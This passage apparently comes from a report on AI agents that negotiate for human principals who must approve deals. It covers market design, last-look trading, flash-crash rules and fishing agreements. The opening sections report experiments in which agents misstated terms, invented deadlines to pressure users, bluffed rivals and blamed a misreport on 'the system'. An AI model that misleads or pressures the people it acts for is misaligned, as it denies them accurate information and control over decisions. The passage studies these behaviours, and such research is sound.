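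A side's payout rose by 13.7% on average when its agent had a user. But in 2.5% of runs, the agent pressured its own user with urgency that had no basis in the game. The rate was 12.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most 2.4% for any other model. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A real user who was away from the screen would have missed that deadline, and the agent would have treated the silence as consent.

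Misreporting was more common. In 13% of runs, agents gave their users wrong terms or left out an important alternative. Rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model did the labelling, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of a researcher who labelled 20 negotiations by hand. Neither invented urgency nor misreporting was associated with higher payouts, so neither seems to help the user.

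In further tests on four of the models, removing the final approval step cut the share of runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user from 13.4% to 4.3%. Payouts barely changed, at 22.5% above the no-user level without the approval step and 24.0% above it with the step. In the full set of models, a user who only sent replies like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, while one who briefed the agent at the start and then replied the same way gained 7.0%. Most of the benefit evidently came from telling the agent what the user wanted, and the approval step mainly gave the agent another chance to misreport.

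This is weaker evidence against ratification than it may seem, because the simulated users had exact scores for every outcome and could pass most of what they knew to the agent. A homeowner, by contrast, may not think of the pipe behind the wall until the contract shows where the units will go. Less misreporting also doesn't mean that users were better informed, because an agent has fewer occasions to report anything when there is no approval step.

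Letting the user read the whole negotiation didn't improve the agents' behavior either. Agents misled or pressured their users in 13.9% of those runs, compared with 13.4% of runs without the transcript. These rates only measure what the agents said, so they don't show whether users who could check the transcript were still fooled.

Agents also bluffed each other. Agents with a user pressed the other side with unfounded urgency in 0.9% of runs, compared with 0.2% for agents without one. In one game, an agent warned that both sides would end up with nothing unless they closed the gap quickly, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 30 of the 40 turns remained. These low rates come from agents that had not been told to bluff, because the researchers had removed instructions that let agents make unsupported claims. A seller can instruct its agent to invent deadlines.

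### Finding out whether the deadline is real

Suppose the kitchen firm's midnight deadline might be a bluff. With the numbers used earlier, binding at once is worth $60. Waiting until seven for a perfect review by the homeowner is worth $90 if the firm is bluffing and nothing if the deadline is real, so waiting is better only if the chance of a bluff is above two-thirds. An agent that could find out whether the firm was bluffing would bind when the deadline was real and wait when it wasn't. If the chances are even, this is worth $75 on average, $15 more than always binding at once.

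The simplest check on a short deadline is for the agent to say that the homeowner can't answer before seven and ask for an extension. A firm that wants the sale and has nobody else waiting has good reason to agree. If most customers' agents said this truthfully, very short deadlines would mostly lose firms sales. But a firm can't easily tell whether the claim is true. In the PRESENT runs, agents with a user presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user. A platform could make such claims more believable by publishing principals' usual answering times.

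The homeowner should also see the deadline in the firm's own written offer, not only in the agent's summary. One PRESENT transcript shows how this can help. Two parties were dividing books, hats and a ball, and an agent told its user that the other side had offered the hats and the ball, when it had offered only the hats. The user approved. The game's software then attached the actual terms to the final approval request, and the user refused them. But the agent had blamed the discrepancy on "the system", so the user kept asking for a deal that the other side had never offered.

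*DECEPTICON* includes a cruder defence, an instruction telling the agent to choose a different item whenever it sees a countdown timer or a vague claim of limited time. This avoids fake deadlines but also gives up offers with real ones, such as the fitter's cancelled slot.

### Accepting now and deciding later

When the agent can't check the deadline, it can accept at once and reserve the right to cancel, as in the earlier model. The renege markets in Niederle and Roth's experiment worked much like this, letting applicants back out of an accepted offer for a one-point penalty. At least two-thirds of the firms still made exploding offers in the last five markets, but the offers did less damage because applicants could leave.

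The fee was low enough that moving to a better firm nearly always left applicants better off. The experiment also gave firms enough time to make all their offers, including new ones after losing an applicant. But a fitter who loses a customer on Friday may have no time to fill Monday's slot, the risk that the $5 cancellation fee covered in that model.

### Rules for the whole market

A buyer who refuses exploding offers may lose those deals, so a whole market can stop such offers more easily than one buyer can. A platform where AI agents trade could require every offer above a certain price to stay open for, say, 24 hours, which would give most consumers time to approve it. This suits sellers who can serve many customers at once, as the April 15 rule suits graduate programmes. A seller with one slot would have to leave it idle while waiting for each customer to answer.

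The platform could also hold proposals for a minute and deliver them together, so that a seller gained nothing by replying a second sooner. This might largely end the habit of taking the first offer, because the order of a list had little effect on the stronger models in the Microsoft study. That is a guess, since Bansal and colleagues tested the order of businesses in search results, not the order of proposals delivered together.

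Where sellers have few places and many possible customers, a match like the gastroenterologists' deals with slow approval more directly. Applicants and programmes submit ranked lists, and the match then pairs them. Applicants decide before any offer exists, so nobody has to wait for an answer. This works for training posts because applicants can compare them in advance. It would be harder for kitchens, because the homeowner can't rank the contracts until the agents have negotiated them.

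## Markets in which prices move while approval is pending

The kitchen firm's offer might lapse overnight, but the price of a kitchen changes little in that time. The price of copper can change much more. Suppose a cable maker's AI agent agrees at noon to buy $100,000 worth of copper from a merchant at the market price, and the merchant promises to keep the offer open at that price until noon the next day so that the cable maker's purchasing manager can approve it. If copper falls by 2% before then, the manager can refuse, buy the copper elsewhere and save $2,000. If it rises by 2%, the manager can approve, and the merchant must sell copper worth $102,000 for $100,000.

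### A right to refuse is an option

The merchant has given the cable maker a free call option, the right to buy at a set price. *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) analyses market-makers in the same way. A market-maker is a dealer who continuously quotes one price for buying and a slightly higher one for selling. These quotes amount to a put (the right to sell at a set price) and a call for anyone who knows more about the price than the dealer does. The dealer loses money to those traders and recovers it from everyone else through the gap between the two prices. In the model, this gap widens when prices are more volatile and narrows in busy, deep markets.

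The option's value depends on how volatile the price is and how long approval takes. Over a short wait, price changes roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ√T, where σ is the annual volatility and T is the approval lag in years. The price moves in the holder's favour about half the time, and the average favourable move is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the right to refuse is worth about 0.4·σ·√T as a share of the price. The table gives the results for the copper at 20% annual volatility, counting 252 trading days of six and a half hours, as on American stock exchanges. A basis point is a hundredth of one percent.

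| Approval lag | Value of the right to refuse, in basis points | On $100,000 of copper |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 0.3 | $3 |
| One minute | 2.5 | $25 |
| One trading hour | 20 | $200 |
| One trading day | 50 | $500 |
| Five trading days | 112 | $1,120 |
| Three months | 400 | $4,000 |

Because the value grows with the square root of time, a wait four times as long costs only twice as much. Waiting for a company board that meets quarterly is therefore expensive, but not extremely so. The first few minutes cost the most per minute, and someone who answers in an hour instead of a day saves the merchant $300.

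The formula works badly around big news, when prices jump instead of drifting. If the cable maker's manager has until the day after an important announcement about copper supplies to decide, the option is worth more than the value in the table.

### Who pays for the wait

The merchant loses whatever the cable maker gains from this option, so the option itself doesn't destroy value. A merchant who understands this will add about $500 to the price of a contract that waits a day for approval. On average, a buyer recovers that money if it refuses whenever copper has fallen, but not if it uses the delay only to check the contract.

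For the second kind of buyer, the review has to prevent enough losses from bad contracts to cover the charge. Suppose 2% of the agent's contracts are bad and each loses $10,000. A review that catches them all saves an average of $200 per contract, which covers the charge for a wait of about an hour. If only 0.6% are bad, the rate at which Liang and Xu's middle-tier models accepted loss-making contracts, the savings cover a wait of about five and a half minutes. If the reviewer catches half the bad contracts, the savings cover a wait only a quarter as long, a much steeper drop than in the kitchen example.

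The damage is worse when both sides need approval. Suppose the cable maker and the merchant would each be $1,000 better off with this contract than dealing elsewhere, and both managers answer a day later. There is about a 43% chance that the price has moved by more than $1,000, in which case one of them gains by refusing. If both answer within an hour, the chance is about 4%. A refusal destroys $2,000 of value between the two companies. Their agents could agree on a new price in minutes, but the managers would then have to approve that price too.

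If the merchant makes no promise while the manager reads, the merchant holds the option, since it can withdraw if copper rises and go ahead if copper falls. A manager who approves without checking the current price then loses about $500 on average over a day's wait. The side that can still refuse gains from a delay, even if the other side asked for it.

The simplest remedy is to leave the price open until approval. The agents can agree on a formula, such as the exchange price at the moment of approval plus $300 for delivery. The manager can still reject the delivery terms, but rejecting the deal after copper falls no longer saves money. The cable maker carries the risk that copper rises, which it can cover by buying futures. This only works for goods with a public price, so it wouldn't help with a custom-built machine. It also doesn't fully solve the problem in company takeovers, where the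 wait for a shareholder vote can last months.

### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers routinely keep the right to refuse a trade, but on a much shorter timescale. Under a practice called last look, a client asks to trade at the dealer's quoted price, and the dealer then takes a moment to accept or reject the request.

Dealers have a reasonable case for last look, the practice of checking a client's trade request before accepting or rejecting it. GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021), from the committee of central banks and traders behind the industry's code of conduct, explains that dealers send quotes to many clients at once, so several may respond together or one may respond to an outdated quote. The dealer therefore checks that the client has enough credit and that the quote still matches the market. During these checks, the client bears the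 risk of being rejected and having to trade elsewhere at a worse price.

The dealer's gain depends on the type of price check. A symmetric check rejects the trade if the price has moved too far in either direction, so the dealer avoids large losses but also gives up large gains. An asymmetric check rejects the trade only if the price has moved against the dealer, which is the merchant's problem in reverse. On a $10 million trade in a currency with 10% annual volatility, rejecting every adverse move after a tenth of a second would be worth about $27 to the dealer, and after one second about $85. These amounts are small, but a large dealer handles a great many trades.

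The GFXC's FX Global Code limits last look without banning it. Under its Principle 17, dealers should use last look only to check that a request is valid and its price is current. They should tell clients how price changes in either direction affect the decision, and how long the decision usually takes. They should not use last look to learn what clients want to trade, or trade on that information during the wait. The one exception is for a dealer who has agreed to find an offsetting trade first and pass the whole amount on to the client. The working group adds that any delay beyond what the checks require goes against the principle.

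That is the 2021 version of the principle, which predates the revised Code of December 2024 announced in GFXC (2025). GFXC's *FX Global Code* (2024) is a statement of good practice and imposes no legal obligations. It still has some force in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority treats following a recognised code as a sign that someone meets the required standards of conduct. The authority has warned that "additional hold time" breaches the Code, as reported in FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*.

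A contract between AI agents could borrow most of this. It could let the principal refuse for any reason except the price, and limit the wait to the time needed to read the terms. The other side couldn't see the manager's reasons, but it could look for patterns in the answers. GFXC's working group suggests that clients watch for high rejection rates and for rejections that take longer than acceptances. A merchant could check whether a cable maker's refusals mostly follow falls in the price of copper. This check would require many contracts, so it would work better for regular customers than for one-time buyers.

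### Races that last microseconds

Even a very short delay can be costly if the other side chooses when to act. When the price of American stock futures jumps in Chicago, quotes for related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast trading firms race to trade against these quotes before their owners can cancel them.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They used the exchange's message records, which include the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data leaves out, and so could identify the losers as well as the winners. The sample covers 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

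On average, each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

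The option formula would have suggested a far smaller figure. If prices moved smoothly, leaving a $100,000 quote exposed for ten microseconds would cost about a cent. The cost is higher because fast firms wait to trade until the price has just moved and the quote is wrong.

Slower traders pay for most of this. The six most active firms did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes taken. An AI agent that leaves a firm offer open while its principal sleeps is in a similar position to the slower traders, because the other side's agent can follow the news overnight and accept only when the offer has become too generous. The agent could protect its principal by making the offer lapse if the market price moves by more than, say, half a percent.

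### Trading in batches

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame speed races between trading firms on the way exchanges handle orders, which is one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if ten firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, only one gets the stale quote, so all ten have a reason to spend money on being slightly faster.

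They propose collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clearing them all at one price. Being first within the interval then gives no advantage. Firms that want the same stale quote have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards its new level, so most of the gain goes to the owner of the quote. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

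The saving might be smaller in practice. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, reach the same conclusion as Budish and colleagues when all information is public. But when some investors have private information, batch auctions in their model let dealers charge a markup and are no longer always better than continuous trading.

Holding an auction every tenth of a second puts fast and slow computers on equal terms but leaves far too little time for a person to approve a trade. If a copper market instead held one auction a day at noon, the purchasing manager could spend the morning reading the terms and then approve a maximum price. A rival whose agent was ready at nine would gain nothing. But everyone would have to wait until noon, including a buyer whose factory had run out of copper at ten. A daily auction would also need many buyers and sellers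 of the same thing, so it would be of little use for kitchens.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

Stock markets also use human judgement after the fact. Computers trade immediately, and an official can later cancel trades that were obviously mistakes.

The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities, describes how shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Many buyers had withdrawn, leaving only "stub quotes", token bids that market-makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price.

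Investors had approved some of these sales in advance by placing stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls below a set level. The staff thought such orders might have set off a chain of automatic selling, though they hadn't confirmed this. Approving in advance avoids the wait, but the approval can cover sales the investor would never have agreed to, such as selling shares worth $30 for a cent each. The staff considered requiring every such order to include a limit on the price, a remedy that would also suit AI agents.

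The exchanges and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The shares had been worth $212.4 million at 2:40 pm, just before the worst of the crash. The rule was to cancel any trade at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so a sale at a 59% loss stood. The usual threshold is 10 to 20% when only a few securities are involved. In exchange-traded funds alone, sellers made 1,148 trades at losses of 50 to 60%. They received about $7.7 million for shares that had been worth roughly $15 million to $19 million.

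The agencies' later report, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), also found that traders may be less willing to trade when they don't know which trades will stand. Someone who buys at $12 during a crash and sells at $25 a minute later faces a large loss if officials cancel only the purchase, because they must then buy the shares at the recovered price. This risk gives buyers a reason to stay away just when sellers need them. In September 2010 the SEC approved new procedures with more objective thresholds for canceling trades.

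FINRA's current rule, *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, generally gives an official 30 minutes after learning of a trade to cancel it. Even in extraordinary circumstances, the official must decide by the start of trading the next day. Where the rule's fixed thresholds apply in normal hours, they are 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% up to $50 and 3% above that. The threshold is 30% for events involving 20 or more securities.

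This rule avoids giving traders a valuable option. If either party could cancel within 30 minutes for any reason, that right would be worth about 14 basis points at 20% volatility. Instead, a neutral official decides whether to cancel, and only after an extreme price. On an ordinary day, a 3% move within half an hour would be more than eight standard deviations, so a trader can hardly count on the rule to escape a bad trade.

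The price is also the only thing the official checks, which is a serious limitation when approving negotiated agreements. Under this rule, the official would catch copper sold at half its value, but not copper sold at a normal price that is the wrong grade for the cable maker's machines.

Blocking a bad trade is simpler than reversing it after others have acted on it, and American regulators now rely less on cancelling trades. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, exchanges block trades outside a moving price band and pause trading in certain conditions. According to a notice published by the SEC (2022), the commission had allowed one exchange to restrict cancellations during regular hours where the bands already give similar protection, and a second exchange planned to do the same.

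### Stopping everyone together

A trading halt gives people time to think without giving anyone a free option, because nobody can trade at the old price during the halt. At 2:45:28 pm on the day of the flash crash, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in the main futures contract on American shares for five seconds so that more buyers could come in. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that the price had just fallen by 12.75 points in about half a second. After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points.

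The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading that afternoon, but only on its own systems, so traders could send the same orders elsewhere. CME Group says three large stocks kept falling as orders moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture, one of the three, fell to one cent while the futures price was already recovering.

This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. CME Group has an interest in showing that its pause worked, and the futures price might have recovered anyway. The CFTC and SEC staff also reported an opposing view, that New York's slowdown attracted buyers and softened the fall. New York had no cancelled trades, and nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades didn't trade there, so New York's slowdown can't have affected those securities directly.

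The staff nevertheless concluded that pauses should cover every market in a stock at once, to give both people and computers time to respond. Such a pause does relatively little harm because it affects everyone equally. Trades happen later, and the price on reopening can reflect what people have learned. But a company that urgently needs cash can't sell its shares during a halt, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins.

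If only the cable maker pauses to decide, copper keeps trading, and either the merchant charges for the wait or the cable maker bears the risk. A platform where AI agents trade could instead suspend all trading in an item while people examine a suspicious run of contracts. But if the agents can move to another platform, the suspension would have the same weakness as New York's slowdown.

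## Races in which a pause invites the other side to defect

Rivals who have agreed to hold back from a race have nobody who can stop them both, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground. Their AI agents agree on a catch limit in an afternoon, but their fisheries ministers take three months to approve it. If only one country cuts its catch during those months, it loses fish to its rival.

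The same slowness does harm after the limit takes effect. If a minister takes months to respond to the other country's overfishing, that country profits from it the whole time. And if both fleets know when the limit will start, they have a reason to catch as much as they can before then.

### Why slow replies make cheating pay

Suppose each country earns $10 million a year if both keep to the limit and $4 million a year if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns at a rate of $14 million a year and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country earns more at that moment by overfishing, whatever the other does, yet both end up poorer if both do it.

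A party that cheats can collect the $14 million rate until the other side responds. The reaction lag, τ, is the time that response takes as a share of the whole interaction. A country that takes a month to respond under a one-year arrangement has a τ of about 0.08.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, measured how much this lag matters. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a randomly assigned partner for each game. In continuous play, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and the other player saw the switch almost at once. In another version, the minute had eight equal steps, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of a step. In a third, each player made a single choice for the whole minute. The payoffs were the same in every version, so only the speed of reply differed.

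Friedman and Oprea fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10 and for being cheated at 0, and varied the other two payoffs. The table shows the share of the minute that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation once players had some experience. Its first row has the same payoffs as the fishing example.

| Payoff for cheating a cooperator (x) | Payoff when both defect (y) | Continuous play | Eight steps | One choice |
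|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In 60-second games with continuous play, most pairs were cooperating within about three seconds and continued until the last few seconds. When one player defected, the other typically responded in about 0.6 seconds.

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in a game with a known end. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, so the planned defection moves back to the beginning. Friedman and Oprea, adapting an argument by the economist Roy Radner, explain why this mostly didn't happen. When replies are quick, a player gains very little by defecting just before the other and loses a lot by defecting much too early.

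A player who strikes first collects x per unit of time during the reaction lag τ, while a player who only ever strikes back will eventually be struck and collect nothing for the same length of time. Striking first therefore gains x·τ, but it also ends cooperation early, which loses 10 − y for each unit of time that cooperation would otherwise have lasted. It is worthwhile only if the other player would, on average, have struck within x·τ/(10 − y) anyway.

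Players can't know exactly when the other will strike. If their chosen moments are spread evenly over a final stretch of the game, the average strike comes halfway through it, so the stretch must be twice as long, or 2x·τ/(10 − y). Cooperation ends with the earlier of the two players' strikes. The median for the earlier of two random moments is about 29% of the way into the stretch, which leaves 71% of it, or 1/√2, without cooperation. The median share of time that a pair spends cooperating is therefore

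c = 1 − √2·x·τ/(10 − y)

Cooperation falls linearly as the lag grows. It falls faster when the gain from cheating is larger or when mutual defection isn't much worse than cooperation.

In continuous play, the formula's predictions were within seven percentage points of the medians in the table. The largest error was in the eight-step games with x = 14 and y = 4, where the formula gives 59% and the students reached 75%. Friedman and Oprea worked out the formula after seeing these results, so the better test is a second round of sessions, in which they split the minute into between two and 60 steps. Cooperation never got started with two or four steps and came close to the continuous level with 60. The medians followed the predicted line closely, but they ran this test with only one pair of payoffs.

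For a one-year fishing limit with the payoffs in the example, the formula gives zero cooperation when τ reaches about 0.30, or 111 days. With the harsher payoffs x = 18 and y = 8, the threshold is about 0.08, or 29 days. Cooperation might disappear sooner, because the formula assumes that the final stretch fits inside the year, which is false for delays longer than about 78 days in the first case and 20 in the second. If each country could answer within a week, they would cooperate for 94% of the year in the first case and 76% in the second.

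These day counts are rough. The players were students who earned about $17.50 each, saw every defection immediately and could reverse any choice. The formula also assumes that both players react equally fast and tolerate small losses, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other equilibria would give other predictions. Two governments have many other dealings, which probably makes them more patient than strangers in a laboratory. But a week of cheating in the game earns only a week's worth of extra money, while a week's lead in a race can decide who wins, so the lag that a race can tolerate is probably much shorter than these counts suggest.

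### Does a known end date make it worse?

Measuring the lag as a share of the game matters a great deal when the formula is extended from a minute to a year. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) provides a partial check. In the study, 192 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, played games lasting either 60 or 20 seconds. Median cooperation was 84% in the longer games and 79% in the shorter ones. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, since a half-second reply takes up more of a shorter game, but the gap is small.

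Players typically stopped cooperating 4.4 seconds before the end of the long games and 2.4 seconds before the end of the short ones, but the formula implies the same number of seconds in both. People seem to judge the time left partly in seconds and partly as a share of the game, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure of 111 days.

Other groups played games that ended at random, after 60 or 20 seconds on average. Median cooperation in the long games was 85%, almost the same as with a fixed ending. In the short games it was 47%, against 79% with a fixed ending. The lower figure is surprising because an earlier study of slower, step-by-step games found more cooperation when the end was uncertain.

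In the long games, 18% of players were still cooperating at the last instant if they knew when the game would end, compared with 65% if they didn't. With practice, players who knew the end time cooperated for longer, and the final defection moved from 5.8 seconds before the end to 3.4. So a known end date needn't destroy cooperation when both sides can respond quickly, but it leaves the last stretch open to defection, which is a drawback of expiry clauses.

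### When the reply itself needs approval

Responding to cheating takes time because someone must notice it, decide what to do and then act. Satellite data and AI monitoring can shorten the first step, and the fishing boats may be able to leave port the next day. But if the agent must wait for the minister's approval to respond, the approval lag adds to the reaction lag. A minister who took three months to approve the limit may well take three months to approve suspending it. In a one-year arrangement, that delay gives τ = 0.25, which is too long for much cooperation even with the milder payoffs.

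The same minister's three-month delay would do much less harm in a ten-year agreement, where τ is 0.025. The formula then gives 92% cooperation with the milder payoffs and 68% with the harsher ones. Slow principals are better suited to long agreements, at least where a few months of cheating can't do permanent damage.

Treaty law imposes a similar delay. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side seriously breaches it, but it must normally give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

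The ministers could instead approve a reply in advance, such as letting an agent raise its country's catch to match the other country's within a day, up to some ceiling. Approval would take just as long, but it could happen before anyone cheats.

Mistakes can also trigger a fast automatic reply. Suppose each country's agent checks satellite data once a day and wrongly concludes 1% of the time that the other country is overfishing. If any alarm leads both countries to overfish for the rest of the year, half of these arrangements will collapse within five weeks, even if nobody cheats.

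Shorter replies do far less damage. If each automatic reply lasts three days, the two countries will lose about 22 days of cooperation a year to false alarms, or 6%. A minister who takes a week to investigate each alarm might avoid most of these losses, but the delay lowers predicted cooperation by about 6% with the milder payoffs and 24% with the harsher ones. The automatic reply is therefore much better than the minister when the payoffs are harsher, but no better when they are milder.

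This only works if the other country's agent recognises the three days of heavier fishing as a reply. If it treats them as a new breach and retaliates, one false alarm can lead both sides to keep retaliating indefinitely. The students in continuous play mostly avoided such feuds. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the defector returned to cooperation unprompted in 82% of cases, and the other player offered a truce in another 16%. Mutual cooperation eventually resumed in 85% of cases. But the students could see exactly what the other player was doing, which isn't true of a country that raises a false alarm.

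A sensible automatic reply would therefore be small and end on its own, and a person would decide on anything larger. The agents could also tell each other why they are responding, which the students couldn't do.

Quick replies can also sustain agreements that ought to fail. Friedman and Oprea describe a computer system from the early 1990s that let American airlines change their fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the Department of Justice, this made it easier to keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. AI agents that match one another's prices within seconds could also keep prices high, without any agreement for a principal to approve.

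### The rush before the start date

Responding faster to violations doesn't help against a rush before an agreement starts, because nobody is breaking it yet. Both countries may intend to honour the catch limit fully from the first day and still fish as hard as they can until then.

Fishing boats seem to have done this in the central Pacific. On 1 January 2015, the island nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of ocean about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) used satellite tracking to see what the boats did beforehand. They assumed that fishing companies could have known about the ban from 1 September 2013, the date of the earliest mention of a full closure they could find online. They compared the area with the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups, which have mostly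 the same species of tuna and which the ban didn't affect.

Fishing was almost identical in the Phoenix Islands and the comparison area until August 2013, after which it rose only in the Phoenix Islands. McDermott and colleagues put the increase at 130%, and the extra fishing equaled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half. The closure came 16 months after it was first mentioned, so each month of notice offset slightly more than a month of the ban.

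Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, instead attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, which they say increased fishing in several countries' waters and on the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had adjusted for sea surface temperature, which did not change their result, and had compared the area with nearby waters that an El Niño would also affect. But tuna move east with the warm water, and the Phoenix Islands lie between the other two island groups, so the same El Niño could have affected the three areas differently. Some boats probably did rush, but part of the 130% increase may be due to tuna having moved.

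Good fishing can easily look like a rush to fish before an area closes. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* reports that tuna boats entered a marine monument off the north-eastern United States between the announcement of its closure and the closure itself, at a time of year when they had not fished there before. It also reports that they fished more just outside the monument, because conditions across the region were good that autumn.

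The gap in that case was only two months and fell outside the main squid and mackerel seasons, so the squid and mackerel boats had no chance to rush, even if they wanted to. When an opportunity comes only once a year, a short wait may not overlap with it.

McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend spending less time designing such policies. In *The blue paradox*, a short account with the same title as the study, Meng adds that speed matters most when a fishery is close to collapse, because the rush could push it past the point of recovery. Otherwise, a ban that lasts long enough makes up for the rush. The Phoenix Islands closure had done so by mid-2016, and Kiribati did not announce that it would reopen the area until 2021.

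The public discussion before a marine reserve or a treaty usually takes months or years, and the rush to act before the restrictions apply can begin as soon as word gets out. If AI agents settle the terms in an afternoon, hardly anyone has time to rush before the deal exists. Nearly all of the rush would then happen while the deal waits for approval, so faster approval would shorten almost all of it.

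### Nuclear tests before a ban

Governments have also rushed to act before a pause began. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks with the Soviet Union and Britain were due to begin. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than in the whole of 1957. Many had little or no explosive yield, and some would have taken place anyway. The Soviet Union also tested through October and set off two more bombs in early November, after the talks had begun.

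After that, the moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It had prepared its tests in secret, and the United States had to prepare its own afterward, so the Soviet Union set off its first explosions before the United States could respond.

A smaller rush of tests preceded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, during the negotiations, and China carried out its last announced test in July 1996.

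Thirty years after its signing ceremony, the treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate voted against it in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

This could have invited states to defect, but they have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The only countries to announce nuclear tests in the two decades after 1996 were India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. The signatories had reasons to hold back that had little to do with the law. The established nuclear powers had already tested extensively, and other countries can easily detect a large explosion. This favourable case is therefore a poor guide to arrangements in which cheating is profitable and hard to see.

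### Promising to stand still

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, unless the state has made clear that it won't become a party.

A duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose while approval is pending is weaker than a true standstill, which is a promise not to worsen the other side's position during that time. A country that catches twice as many fish as usual for three months makes its neighbour worse off, but it probably doesn't defeat a treaty whose purpose is to manage the stock for decades, whereas fishing the stock to extinction would.

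A state can also end the duty just by announcing that it won't ratify. The United States did this in May 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed less than 18 months earlier. The article names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. The United States hasn't ratified the Vienna Convention itself, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

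The duty also starts late. The tests of September and October 1958 took place before the talks began, and the boat crews in the Phoenix Islands were responding to news of a plan. The International Law Commission had proposed extending the duty to states that were still negotiating, but the conference that adopted the convention left out this extension.

Two parties can write a better standstill for themselves. The fishing countries' agents could agree that until the ministers decide, neither country will catch more in a month than its monthly average for the year before the talks. If the limit were instead based on the month before signing, both countries would have a reason to fish heavily in that month to raise their allowance.

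Such a promise has to bind before the ministers approve the main agreement, so the agents need separate authority to make it. The ministers could give that authority before the talks start. The risk would be small, because the standstill only requires their fleets to carry on as they are. Cutting the catch to the new limit straight away would be a much bigger step, and would amount to provisional application of the agreement.

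The agents could also make the rush unprofitable without binding anyone early. Under the agreement, any fish a country catches above its old average after the day of signing could count against its allowance in the first year. This clause takes effect only if the ministers approve the agreement, so they remain free to refuse. But it deters a rush only as far as the fleets expect approval. If they think there's an even chance that the ministers will refuse, they'll see an even chance of keeping the extra fish without losing any allowance.

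Nuclear tests don't lend themselves to this treatment, because a country can't give back what it learned from an explosion.

### What a year's wait means for frontier AI

The same wait does more harm when what the parties want to limit is changing quickly, and few things have changed as quickly as AI. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model can complete at a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's November 2026 update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours.

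At that rate, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which makes it ten times longer. If two governments signed an agreement on AI today and took a year to ratify it, the best models might go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even in a one-month wait, the time horizon would grow by about 20%.

The doubling time seems to be the more reliable part of this estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10% error in the doubling time, the yearly increase could be anywhere from eightfold to thirteenfold.

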